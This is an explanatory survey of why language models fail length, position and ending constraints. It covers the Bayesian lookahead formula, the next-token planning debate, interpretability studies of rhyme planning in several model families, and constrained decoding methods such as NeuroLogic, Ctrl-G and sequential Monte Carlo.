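To study counting, Zhang and colleagues had models state the number of words at the end of each text. When the limit was short, models tended to write too much and report fewer words than they had written. When it was long, they tended to write too little and report more words than they had written. GLM-4-9B reported the number in the request even when its text had a different length. These errors show that a model couldn't have used its own count to correct the text, though a count stated afterwards doesn't reveal what the model was tracking as it wrote.

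Reasoning helps mainly with short texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote drafts in its reasoning, counted the words and made corrections, but this failed at greater lengths, where a full draft and count would take thousands of extra tokens. Reasoning raised Claude's overall score on exact lengths by 6 points and Qwen3-32B's by only 0.2, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4 points lower with reasoning than without it. Zhang and colleagues used medium reasoning effort where a model allowed a choice.

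Exact counts were still difficult in 2026, even for short texts. The models Vasileva tested met a constraint on the exact number of words or characters no more than 15% of the time, though most of these prompts also included other constraints. In one prompt with a single constraint, Claude 4.7 Opus had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted the sentences, counted the words, noticed errors and revised the draft. The final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

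The difference between tokens and words may partly explain miscounting. *Length Value Model* (2026) adapts LIFEBench to set lengths in each model's own tokens. Scores on that version aren't comparable with the original scores, so they can't show how much switching from words to tokens reduces miscounting.

Models can also fail to put required content in the right place in a long text. LongGenBench, as Kutomanov describes it, sets requirements for particular places in an answer of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. LIFT-Bench likewise attaches constraints to single sections. On LongGenBench, models noticeably departed from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met 24% of the requirements for particular places. It wrote 94% of the required parts at that length, but 66% when the answer had to be twice as long. About 45% of the long answers broke down into repetition.

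## Theory of why later requirements are hard for word-by-word generation

A requirement at the end of a text should affect the choice of every word before it. Probability theory gives the exact size of that effect, which is what a model leaves out when it ignores the requirement.

### The lookahead formula

Let C be the event that the finished text meets the constraint. This is different from the model having read the request, since a model can read a request and still fail it. Suppose the model has written part of a text and is about to choose a token. There are two ways to write the chance that it picks a particular token and also ends up meeting the constraint:

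P(token | text so far) × P(C | text so far plus that token)

P(C | text so far) × P(token | text so far, C)

The first follows the order of writing. The second starts from the texts that succeed and asks how many of them continue with this token. The two are equal, so dividing by P(C | text so far) gives a form of Bayes' rule:

P(token | text so far, C) = P(token | text so far) × P(C | text so far plus that token) / P(C | text so far).

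The left side is the probability the token should have if the model is to produce only successful texts, in the same proportions as it would naturally write them. The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The ratio after it, the lookahead, is the chance of success after this token divided by the average chance over all possible tokens, so a token that doubles the chance of success should become twice as probable.

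*FUDGE* (2021), a method for steering a model's output, uses this rule. When it steered a text towards a list of words about space, the text mentioned a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list, but it led easily to "Earth", which was.

An example with invented numbers shows how much lookahead can matter. A sentence has to end in "math", and the model is choosing between two openings.

| Opening | Ordinary probability | Chance of then reaching "math" | Product | Probability given success |
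|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The beach" | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 15% |
| B: "The teacher" | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 85% |

The products add up to a 5.9% overall chance of success, of which B accounts for 5.0 points. Given the constraint, the model should therefore choose B about 85% of the time. A model that ignores the ending chooses A 90% of the time and fails on 94% of its attempts. Using lookahead only to choose the opening would raise its success rate to 43%, even though both openings look fine when the model chooses between them.

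Restarting after every failure would also give the right mixture of openings, but slowly. The average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*), or about 17 here.

Always choosing B would succeed even more often, 50% of the time if the model ignored the ending afterwards. The formula still gives A some probability to preserve the natural variety of successful sentences, some of which begin with A. Someone who only wants one good sentence doesn't need that variety, so exact sampling is a stricter goal than meeting a constraint.

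### Ruling out impossible tokens

Many tools enforce a constraint by blocking any token that would make it impossible to meet. In the example, both openings can still lead to "math", so the tool blocks neither. The model still picks A 90% of the time, and the tool has to force "math" in later.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such forcing. The task was to write a sentence ending with "in the park". Guidance, a blocking tool, produced a fragment about a suspect's silhouette that ended "heavily secured.in the park". The paper's own method, which estimates the lookahead, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

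In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had a model continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Blocking alone sometimes couldn't produce a sensible continuation. One attempt got stuck at "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" because "mortgage" is too long. Another said that something would take at least 12 more "meet", which is an allowed four-letter word but is likely after "12 more" only as the start of "meetings".

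Calculating the lookahead exactly means adding up the probabilities of every continuation that meets the constraint. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the chance that a text ends in "love". The calculation is hard because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. If tokens were independent, the calculation would be trivial, but the model could not write sensible text.

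Searching for the single most probable text that meets the constraint is a different goal and has its own problems. In Lew and colleagues' example, an intensive search continued "The Fed says" with just "no". The model gave that continuation a probability of about 1 in 125,000. Every longer continuation was even less probable, because the model spread their total probability over so many of them.

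### The claim that these models cannot plan

Some critics argue that a system trained to predict the next token can't plan at all. The best-known examples come from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues on their tests of GPT-4. Newport's *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* retells two of them.

In the first test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. The total has to rise by 14, or two sevens, so the 4 should become a 6. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. In the second test, they asked for a poem that made sense and whose last line was its first line in reverse. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so the last line had to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

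The poem illustrates a planning constraint well. Almost any first line makes the task impossible, but the problem isn't apparent until the end. A poet who thought about the last line first might open with "Sun follows rain", which also makes sense backwards. The equation is weaker evidence because Bubeck blamed GPT-4's "shaky" arithmetic, and a model that calculates the difference of 14 before answering has little left to plan.

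Newport concludes that language models will never be able to plan, regardless of their size or training, because their architecture is "static and feedforward" and can't repeat or revise a computation. This describes how a model computes a single token, but the model then reads that token and runs again, so it can work through a problem in the text it writes. Reasoning models do this, and their success on COLLIE is hard to reconcile with Newport's conclusion. Models also show signs of planning without writing out intermediate steps. In one experiment, a model that was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit" switched to "habit" after researchers suppressed its internal features for "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) discusses this result.

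### Failing to carry out a plan and failing to learn one

The argument about planning often runs together two problems, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, separate. One arises while a model writes. If each token has a small chance ε of being wrong, the chance that a text of L tokens has no errors is

(1 − ε)^L.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token text has only a 13% chance of containing no errors. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun have used this argument against autoregressive models.

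Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may still have learned a good plan, since it nearly always predicts the right next step. A program that detects errors and backtracks could recover the plan. The formula also assumes only one correct answer, which suits a long calculation better than a sentence, where many different words would do. It also treats errors as equally likely at every word, whereas in the "math" example the first choice causes the failure.

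The other problem arises in training. Developers normally train a model by showing it a correct answer up to some point and having it predict the next token, a method called teacher forcing. The model sees the correct earlier tokens even where it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it can therefore learn to predict the next token without learning to plan.

They tested the idea with a puzzle in which several separate paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the path from the center to a given goal. Suppose one path runs 5, 12, 40, 71 and another runs 5, 33, 8, 26. The model sees a shuffled list of the links and has to get from 5 to 26. The puzzle is easy to solve by starting at 26 and tracing the links back.

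In training, however, the model can predict most of the answer without doing that. Once it sees 33, it can look up the link from 33 to find 8, then the link from 8 to find 26. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Only the first step, from 5 to 33, requires looking ahead. Once the model has mastered the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later steps about how to choose the first.

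The researchers trained three models on up to 200,000 puzzles: a small Transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a Transformer. All three fit the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape and size, they did no better than random guessing, choosing the right path about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

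Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the center, even those trained from scratch solved the puzzle. The second change hid the correct earlier steps during training, which removed the shortcut. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but on some easier puzzles the models learned to solve new examples. They learned the last steps first and worked back towards the beginning.

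The puzzle shows that next-token training can fail on a simple task that needs lookahead. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls it a conjecture that such training fails in the same way on ordinary writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to plan the backstory that makes them work, but they don't test this.

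A sentence that has to end in "math" is like the puzzle in that its last word is easy to predict from the request and the rest of the sentence. Training on that word therefore teaches the model little about preparing for an ending. This may be one reason why training on successful answers helped so little with the global constraints in CTGBench.

But partial progress doesn't help with the first step of the puzzle. A model that traces the path back correctly except for one link ends up with a useless answer, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's proof that learning can take exponentially long depends on this. Partial progress helps more in language, where a model that has only noticed that "teacher" and "math" often go together will already predict openings a little better and can improve from there.

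### Limits on computation

Even perfect training could not teach a model to do more computation than its design allows. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, who are not the group behind CommonGen, proved that some constraints are out of reach for this reason. They use logical formulas whose variables can each be 1 (true) or 0 (false), such as

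(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄).

The values 1, 1, 0, 1 make this formula true. Suppose a valid text is any formula followed by values that make it true. Checking such a text is quick. But to write the first value safely, a model has to determine whether any solution begins with that value.

The proof turns any formula into a related one that always has a solution, but has one beginning with 1 exactly when the original formula can be solved. A model that gave the right probability for that first 1 would therefore also determine whether the original formula has a solution, and no known method does that quickly for every formula.

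Lin and colleagues conclude that no standard autoregressive model can learn to give positive probability to all the valid texts and nothing else, or even to approximate the right next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. More training data would not help, and a larger model would help only if its size or running time grew faster than any fixed power of the text's length. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

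*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* shows that even requiring an exact length can be this hard. It describes an artificial model that writes random values for a formula's variables, then stops if they make the formula true and adds one more token if they don't. The chance of getting the shorter length is the share of all combinations of values that make the formula true. For the formula above, that is 11 of 16, or 69%. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and calculating the exact chance is at least as hard as counting all the solutions.

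The paper connects this result to familiar failures, such as a line of verse that is one syllable too long, but the connection is loose. The hard cases are models built to encode difficult formulas, and no one has shown that sentence lengths in English are hard in the same way. The theorem also concerns exact sampling, while a user needs only one text that works. Many ten-word sentences end in "math", and people write them without counting the alternatives. So the results don't imply that a language model must fail at this task.

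The theory is more useful for explaining which constraints are easy. A fixed beginning needs no lookahead, which is consistent with COLLIE's position effect. Fixed endings are also easy for very simple models that use only the last few words, because a program can work backward from the ending and calculate the chance of reaching it from each possible sequence of those words.

### Why the order of writing is not the limit

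None of these results shows that a left-to-right model can't plan. The chain rule, which defines autoregressive generation, can express any distribution over complete texts as a product of next-token probabilities, even a distribution containing only texts with the right ending. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but note that it concerns what a model could represent, not what it will learn.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what the next-token scores have to contain. They start from a model that scores complete texts and convert it into one that scores tokens. Unless the token ends the text, its score is

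score of token = immediate reward + value of the possible continuations.

If the immediate reward for each opening is the logarithm of its ordinary probability, the value of its continuations is the logarithm of the chance that they reach "math". Opening A scores log 0.9 + log 0.01, or about −4.7, and B scores log 0.1 + log 0.5, or about −3.0. Converting these scores back into probabilities gives 15% for A and 85% for B, the same result as Bayes' rule. A model with the right scores would therefore account for the ending when choosing its opening, even though it produces only one token at a time.

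Blondel and colleagues' conversion works backwards from the end of every possible text and requires a model that can represent any scoring function. It shows that the right scores exist, but not that a network of practical size can compute them or learn them in training. The limits are therefore the computation available for each token and what the model learns in training.

Both limits help explain why written reasoning is useful. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future* that a standard model makes one pass through its network for each token, however difficult the choice. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning first, it makes 300 more passes, and each can use the results of earlier ones. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) also describes autoregressive Transformers as limited in what they can express, but less so when they write enough intermediate steps.

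In the path puzzle, a model could write "26, 8, 33, 5" as its working and then reverse it. Each step would be a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite earlier theoretical work in which models could learn otherwise unlearnable tasks once the training data included every step. Their own models failed on a training set that never put such steps before the answer.

Lin and colleagues prove that writing hidden text before the answer lets a model produce kinds of text that it otherwise couldn't, but writing it after the answer doesn't. For example, a model could privately choose some values and then write a formula that they satisfy. Drafting a sentence from its last word is similar, because the writer settles the difficult part first and fits the rest around it. Reasoning helps less when the model has to solve a formula someone else has chosen, because under the same assumption from complexity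 theory, no reasoning of manageable length can solve every such formula.

### Tokens that hide spelling

Constraints on letters and characters are hard for a separate reason. A model receives each token as a number that doesn't encode its spelling. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "snowing" becomes the two numbers 6729 and 278, which contain no information that the word has seven letters or that the fourth is "w". The model has to learn such facts indirectly, for instance from texts that spell words out.

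This could explain many of the failures on COLLIE's character counts and fixed letters, even if the model can plan ahead. A model might plan a sentence well and still not know how many characters it contains.

Limited knowledge of spelling can't explain why models put whole words in the wrong place. The prompt already contains the required word, and the model can copy its tokens without knowing its letters. GPT-4 did far better with fixed first words than with fixed last words, even though a word like "math" is spelled the same in both positions. Spelling also can't explain the failures in Sakai and colleagues' experiment, where only the order of the words changed.

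Perfect knowledge of spelling does not remove the need for lookahead either. In Lew and colleagues' test with short words, a program checked the letters, so the model didn't need to handle spelling. It still wrote "mortg" because it had no signal that the only natural way to finish the word would break the rule.

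## Evidence from inside the model on whether it plans ahead

A model can end a line on the right word without having prepared for it, so finished texts are weak evidence of planning. Some researchers therefore look for plans in activations, the numbers a model computes for each token. Most of this work uses rhyming couplets, because the last word of the first line limits which words can end the second. Researchers can check whether the model already represents a rhyme at the line break, several words before it needs one, and whether that representation affects the words in between. A model that chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line is improvising.

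The studies use three main methods. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict something, such as the coming rhyme, from the model's activations. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes, to see how the text changes. Activation patching replaces the activations at one place with those from a run on another prompt, much as Senthil Kumar copied signals between runs with and without reasoning. Probing can only show that information is present, while steering and patching can show that it affects the output. However, a large change to the activations can also have effects that never occur in normal writing.

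### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known study is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers approximated part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

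Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. The sound of "grab it" had activated rhyme features, which activated the features for both words. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to suit the new ending.

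The researchers also injected words unrelated to the poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the second line end in the injected word 70% of the time, even where this broke the rhyme. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to "green". In a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing in the line leads up to "green". The 70% therefore measures how often the injected word appeared, and is weaker evidence of how often the model wrote a line that led up to it.

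When Lindsey and colleagues steered at each token in turn, only steering at the line break had any effect. This is their most direct evidence that the plan is there, but it comes from a single poem. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their features may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

### Information that is present but unused

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why a successful probe is not enough to show that a model plans ahead. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict many of its later tokens, but continuing the sequence takes no planning.

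The researchers demonstrated the problem with short stories. Each prompt asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal, and for some models a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. They then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. Other tokens may have held some of the relevant information, and the sentences also gave the model little reason to plan. One introduced a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many other animals.

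*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) made the same comparison with couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word after it. On ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so this advance information is not present in everything a model writes.

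To find out whether the models used it, Ma and Rui patched activations between first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". After one successful patch, a line that should have rhymed with "fright" became "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
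|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. This model processes each token through 62 layers, and the influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another.

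The other large models seem to have kept using the rhyme word itself. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching that word worked at every layer. By the late layers, the line break had presumably already picked up the original rhyme, so late patches to the word should have done little if the models had relied on the copy at the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too wide for that to matter.

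### How much of the line leads up to the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents something about a later word in advance, and this helps to bring the word about. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words that come before it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten families of rhyming words. To steer a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they calculated

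steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for "pain" lines − average activations for "sick" lines)

and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. When they added it at the last word, nearly all of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. When they added it at the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

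To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines of couplets, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer called for a rhyme. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose that rhyme at a similar rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present even in models with a billion parameters.

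Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest wrote an exact rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines, but it usually began the second line with little planning. Partway through that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line and carried forward information about its sound, which the model used to choose a rhyming word. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two words early. Some lines became strings of rhymes, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray".

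Steering at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning. They then tested whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and steered the models towards the new rhyme again. The models produced that rhyme about equally often from either beginning, so the words written under steering had not made it any more likely.

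The same models did plan over shorter distances. The 14-billion-parameter model continued "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because features for "accountant" were already active. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. The smallest models always chose "a". In a similar test, small models could work out how many dogs were left but wrote "there are 1 dog", so they failed to use the upcoming number when choosing the verb.

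### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues find planning everywhere, Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets, and Ma and Rui find an active plan at the line break in one model out of 14. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Steering at the last word of the first line is close to changing the word itself. A model that improvises by looking back at that word would also switch to the new rhyme, so the switch doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation. The line break is a better place to test, and the studies mostly agree there. Both Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui find a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and little or none in Qwen3 and Llama models.

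The results on missing last words are better evidence for planning, but they don't show how early it starts. A model that settles on "night" just before writing "in the" would pass the test of Maar and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen saw signs of such short-range planning in a small minority of couplets. Maar and colleagues' test is also more sensitive, because they remove the first line and can then detect even a slight bias towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and also steer the model, and these much stronger influences can hide a slight bias. Both results would follow if the models prepared for their rhymes weakly and mostly in the last few words.

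The choice between steering and patching does not explain the differences at the line break. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering, the new rhyme appeared in 85% to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's lines across the most responsive layers, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B again hardly responded.

Size alone doesn't explain these differences either, because Gemma2 9B responded and Llama-3.1-70B did not, though within the Gemma-3 family the effect appeared only in the largest model. Tokenization alone doesn't explain them. Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine a comma and the line break after it into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate, but the smaller Gemma-3 models split text the same way as the largest and showed no effect. Some difference in design or training between the families probably matters, but none of these studies isolates it.

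Evidence suggests that small models improvise rhymes rather than plan them. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adapted Anthropic's experiment to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering affected the rhyme only when applied at the end of the prompt, right before the model had to produce the rhyme. When steering was applied at the line break, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

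Small models can still rhyme well. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" with no sign of a plan. Jacopin considers the failure to find a plan in small models a limit on Anthropic's result, not a refutation. That seems right, since Ma and Rui also found no active plan at the line break in models of this size. Their result for Gemma-3-27B is the best independent support for the Anthropic study, because outside researchers can't examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations.

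### From one rhyme to several exact positions

These two models are counterexamples to the claim that the architecture prevents planning. But a rhyme is a loose constraint in a very familiar form. Many words rhyme with "light", and the line can end after six words or nine, whereas COLLIE's beach sentence needs three particular words in exact places.

Models seem to plan for a sound more reliably than for a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried steering models towards one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering towards a family of rhymes. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop only in larger models, which would fit the 70% success rate with injected words in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

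A model can also have a word ready but put it in the wrong place. Maar and colleagues saw models produce a suitable rhyming word too early, before the line would naturally end. GPT-4o similarly misplaced words on COLLIE. None of the couplet studies tested whether a model could prepare for two fixed words at once, or reach a rhyme after an exact number of words.

### Keeping track of length

Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count when it has to fit text into lines of fixed width. Such text is common in training data, for example in emails and code. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, gave the model prose broken at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

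In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, so the model writes the word. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line first. It makes this decision in three steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line.
2. It compares the total with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters are left.
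3. It compares that estimate with the length of the word it is about to write.

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal count with a different one, the model changed where it broke the line. The model therefore uses the count, unlike the animals in Hanna and Ameisen's stories.

But the count appears to be approximate. Probes that read it were typically off by about five characters, while the COLLIE task requires exactly 82. The mechanism also covers only the next word. It tests whether the most likely one fits, and the researchers found no sign that it lowers the probability of every word that is too long. To write a sentence of exactly 82 characters, the model has to choose words that bring the sentence to a natural end at that point.

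A model's internal state also contains a rough estimate of how long its answer will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to school math problems, the average error was 42 tokens before the model wrote its first token and 37 tokens during writing, compared with 59 and 70 for always guessing the median. Across all the natural-language tasks, average errors during writing ranged from 37 to 196 tokens. When the task was to count down from a given number, which fixes the length of the answer, the error for Llama-3.1-8B was about 4 tokens.

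This estimate can affect the output. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations in the direction the probe had found made its math answers longer, and pushing the activations the other way made the answers shorter. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that scaling a few units in a model's second layer changed the length of the output without making it less informative. These units became more active when the prompt specified a length.

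Most answers in the study by Merzouk and colleagues had no required length, so the study shows that models anticipate roughly how long they will write, not that they aim for an exact total. The probe's error of 37 tokens is longer than most sentences, though the models may hold a more precise count in a form that a simple probe can't read. If the internal estimate is rough, that would help explain why models on COLLIE met ranges more often than exact targets.

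## Experiments that add search or change the order of writing

If a model prepares only roughly for what comes later, an outside program can do some of the preparation. One way is to change the decoding method, which is the procedure that turns the model's token probabilities into text. This doesn't change the model's weights, so if a weak model then succeeds, part of its earlier failure came from a lack of search. But the added program often also counts words or inserts the required ones, so a higher score may come from that help instead of from looking ahead.

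### Blocking tokens and searching for required words

The simplest method is token masking, which blocks any token that would break the constraint. It works well for a ban on the letter "e" because any violation is visible at once. But it can lead to dead ends, such as "mortg" in the five-letter test by Lew and colleagues.

Beam search can recover from a bad start because it keeps several drafts. NeuroLogic, by Lu and colleagues, adapts beam search to required and forbidden words. In each round, it discards drafts that contain a forbidden word and groups the rest by which required words they include. It then takes the best draft from each group in turn, so drafts with only the easy words can't crowd out one with a hard word.

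On CommonGen, this raised GPT-2's coverage from 8.3% to 96.0% without any training on the task. That gain overstates the value of search, because GPT-2 can't follow instructions and, without search, had little to steer it toward the required words. In a fairer test, on models already trained on the task, coverage rose from 82.2% to 97.7% for GPT-2 and from 89.7% to 98.5% for T5-Large.

NeuroLogic ranks drafts by what they already contain. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, add an estimate of what is still to come. For each candidate token, the program lets the model continue for a few more tokens and records the highest probability that any missing word reaches along the way. The score is

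score = log P(text so far) + λ₁ × (share of a required phrase already written) + λ₂ × log P(best missing word in the continuation),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. In one example, the word "snow" is still missing. "Summer" is a more probable next word than "winter", but "snow" is more likely to follow "winter", so the program prefers "winter".

With off-the-shelf GPT-2, lookahead raised coverage only from 96.7% to 97.1%. The sentences improved more, and human raters' overall score rose from 2.50 to 2.70 on a three-point scale. When a fine-tuned GPT-2 had to use dog, scrub, soap and water, it wrote "A dog is scrubbing his paws with soap and water" without lookahead and "A man is scrubbing a dog with soap and water" with it. A search can nearly always fit in a required word, so lookahead mainly affects whether the word makes sense in the sentence.

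### A helper model that estimates the chance of success

A short trial continuation gives only a crude estimate of the lookahead. An exact calculation is infeasible for a large language model but manageable for a much simpler one, so *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two models. The simpler one is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among a fixed set of hidden states and generates each token according to its current state. Because the probabilities of later tokens depend only on that state, a program can work backwards from the end of the text, calculating the chance of meeting the constraint from every state at every position.

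The researchers train the helper on text sampled from the language model, so that the two roughly agree. They then choose each token with a probability proportional to

P_model(token | text so far) × P_helper(C | text so far plus that token),

where C again means that the finished text meets the constraint. The language model contributes the wording and the helper contributes the lookahead. If a token would make the constraint impossible to meet, the helper's factor is zero, so every finished text complies.

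This first version, called GeLaTo, handles only required words. Zhang and colleagues extended it in Ctrl-G to any constraint that they can express as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text from left to right and tracks its progress by moving between states. For the constraint that the phrase "gets cold" must appear, three states are enough:

1. No part of the phrase is in progress.
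2. The last word was "gets".
3. The phrase has appeared.

The program works backwards over every combination of hidden state and automaton state. A new constraint needs a new automaton but no new training.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on story passages, using the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and a helper with about 2 billion parameters. The table shows results when the new text had to include given phrases and stay within a length range. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, scored quality from 1 to 5.

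| System | Continuing a story: success | Quality | Filling a gap: success | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 1% | 3.88 | 3% | 2.74 |
| Tulu 2 with Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 | 100% | 3.59 |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 4.26 | 27% | 3.10 |

Meeting the constraints did not make Tulu 2's writing worse. Filling a gap is the better test of planning, because the new text has to lead into the passage that follows. Ctrl-G gave Tulu 2 only the passage before the gap and treated the passage after it as part of the constraint, so the helper model had to guide the text toward that later passage. Raters still scored the results above those of GPT-4, which was given both passages.

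GPT-4 would probably have met the constraints more often if a checker had selected among its answers. For every system, the researchers drew 128 answers to each prompt and kept the most probable one, whether or not it met the constraints. The two versions of Tulu 2 also had different extra training, so the comparison between them is not exact.

Better helpers seem to improve the writing, as lookahead did in beam search. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares an improved helper with a standard one on CommonGen. With either helper, every sentence contained all the required words, but the improved one raised the BLEU score from 29.0 to 32.1.

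### Weighting, dropping and copying drafts

In sequential Monte Carlo, which needs no helper, the model writes many drafts in parallel. At intervals, a program weights the drafts, drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones.

One COLLIE prompt asks for a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the 4th, 8th and 11th are "Glasgow", "in" and "and". Grand and colleagues use 16 drafts and four steps:

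1. The model writes three words of each draft. The program adds "Glasgow" and multiplies the draft's weight by the probability that the model gave that word.
2. The model writes three more words. The program adds "in" and updates the weight in the same way.
3. The model writes two more words, and the program adds "and".
4. The model writes the last seven words. The program then picks one finished draft at random, with chances proportional to the weights.

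Between steps, the program can draw a new set of drafts from the old set, again with chances proportional to the weights. Here is that draw with only four drafts. The probabilities and the draft "He moved to" are invented.

| Draft | Probability of "Glasgow" next | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students at | 3% | 75% | 3 |
| He moved to | 1% | 25% | 1 |
| The big brown | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
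| The year begins | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |

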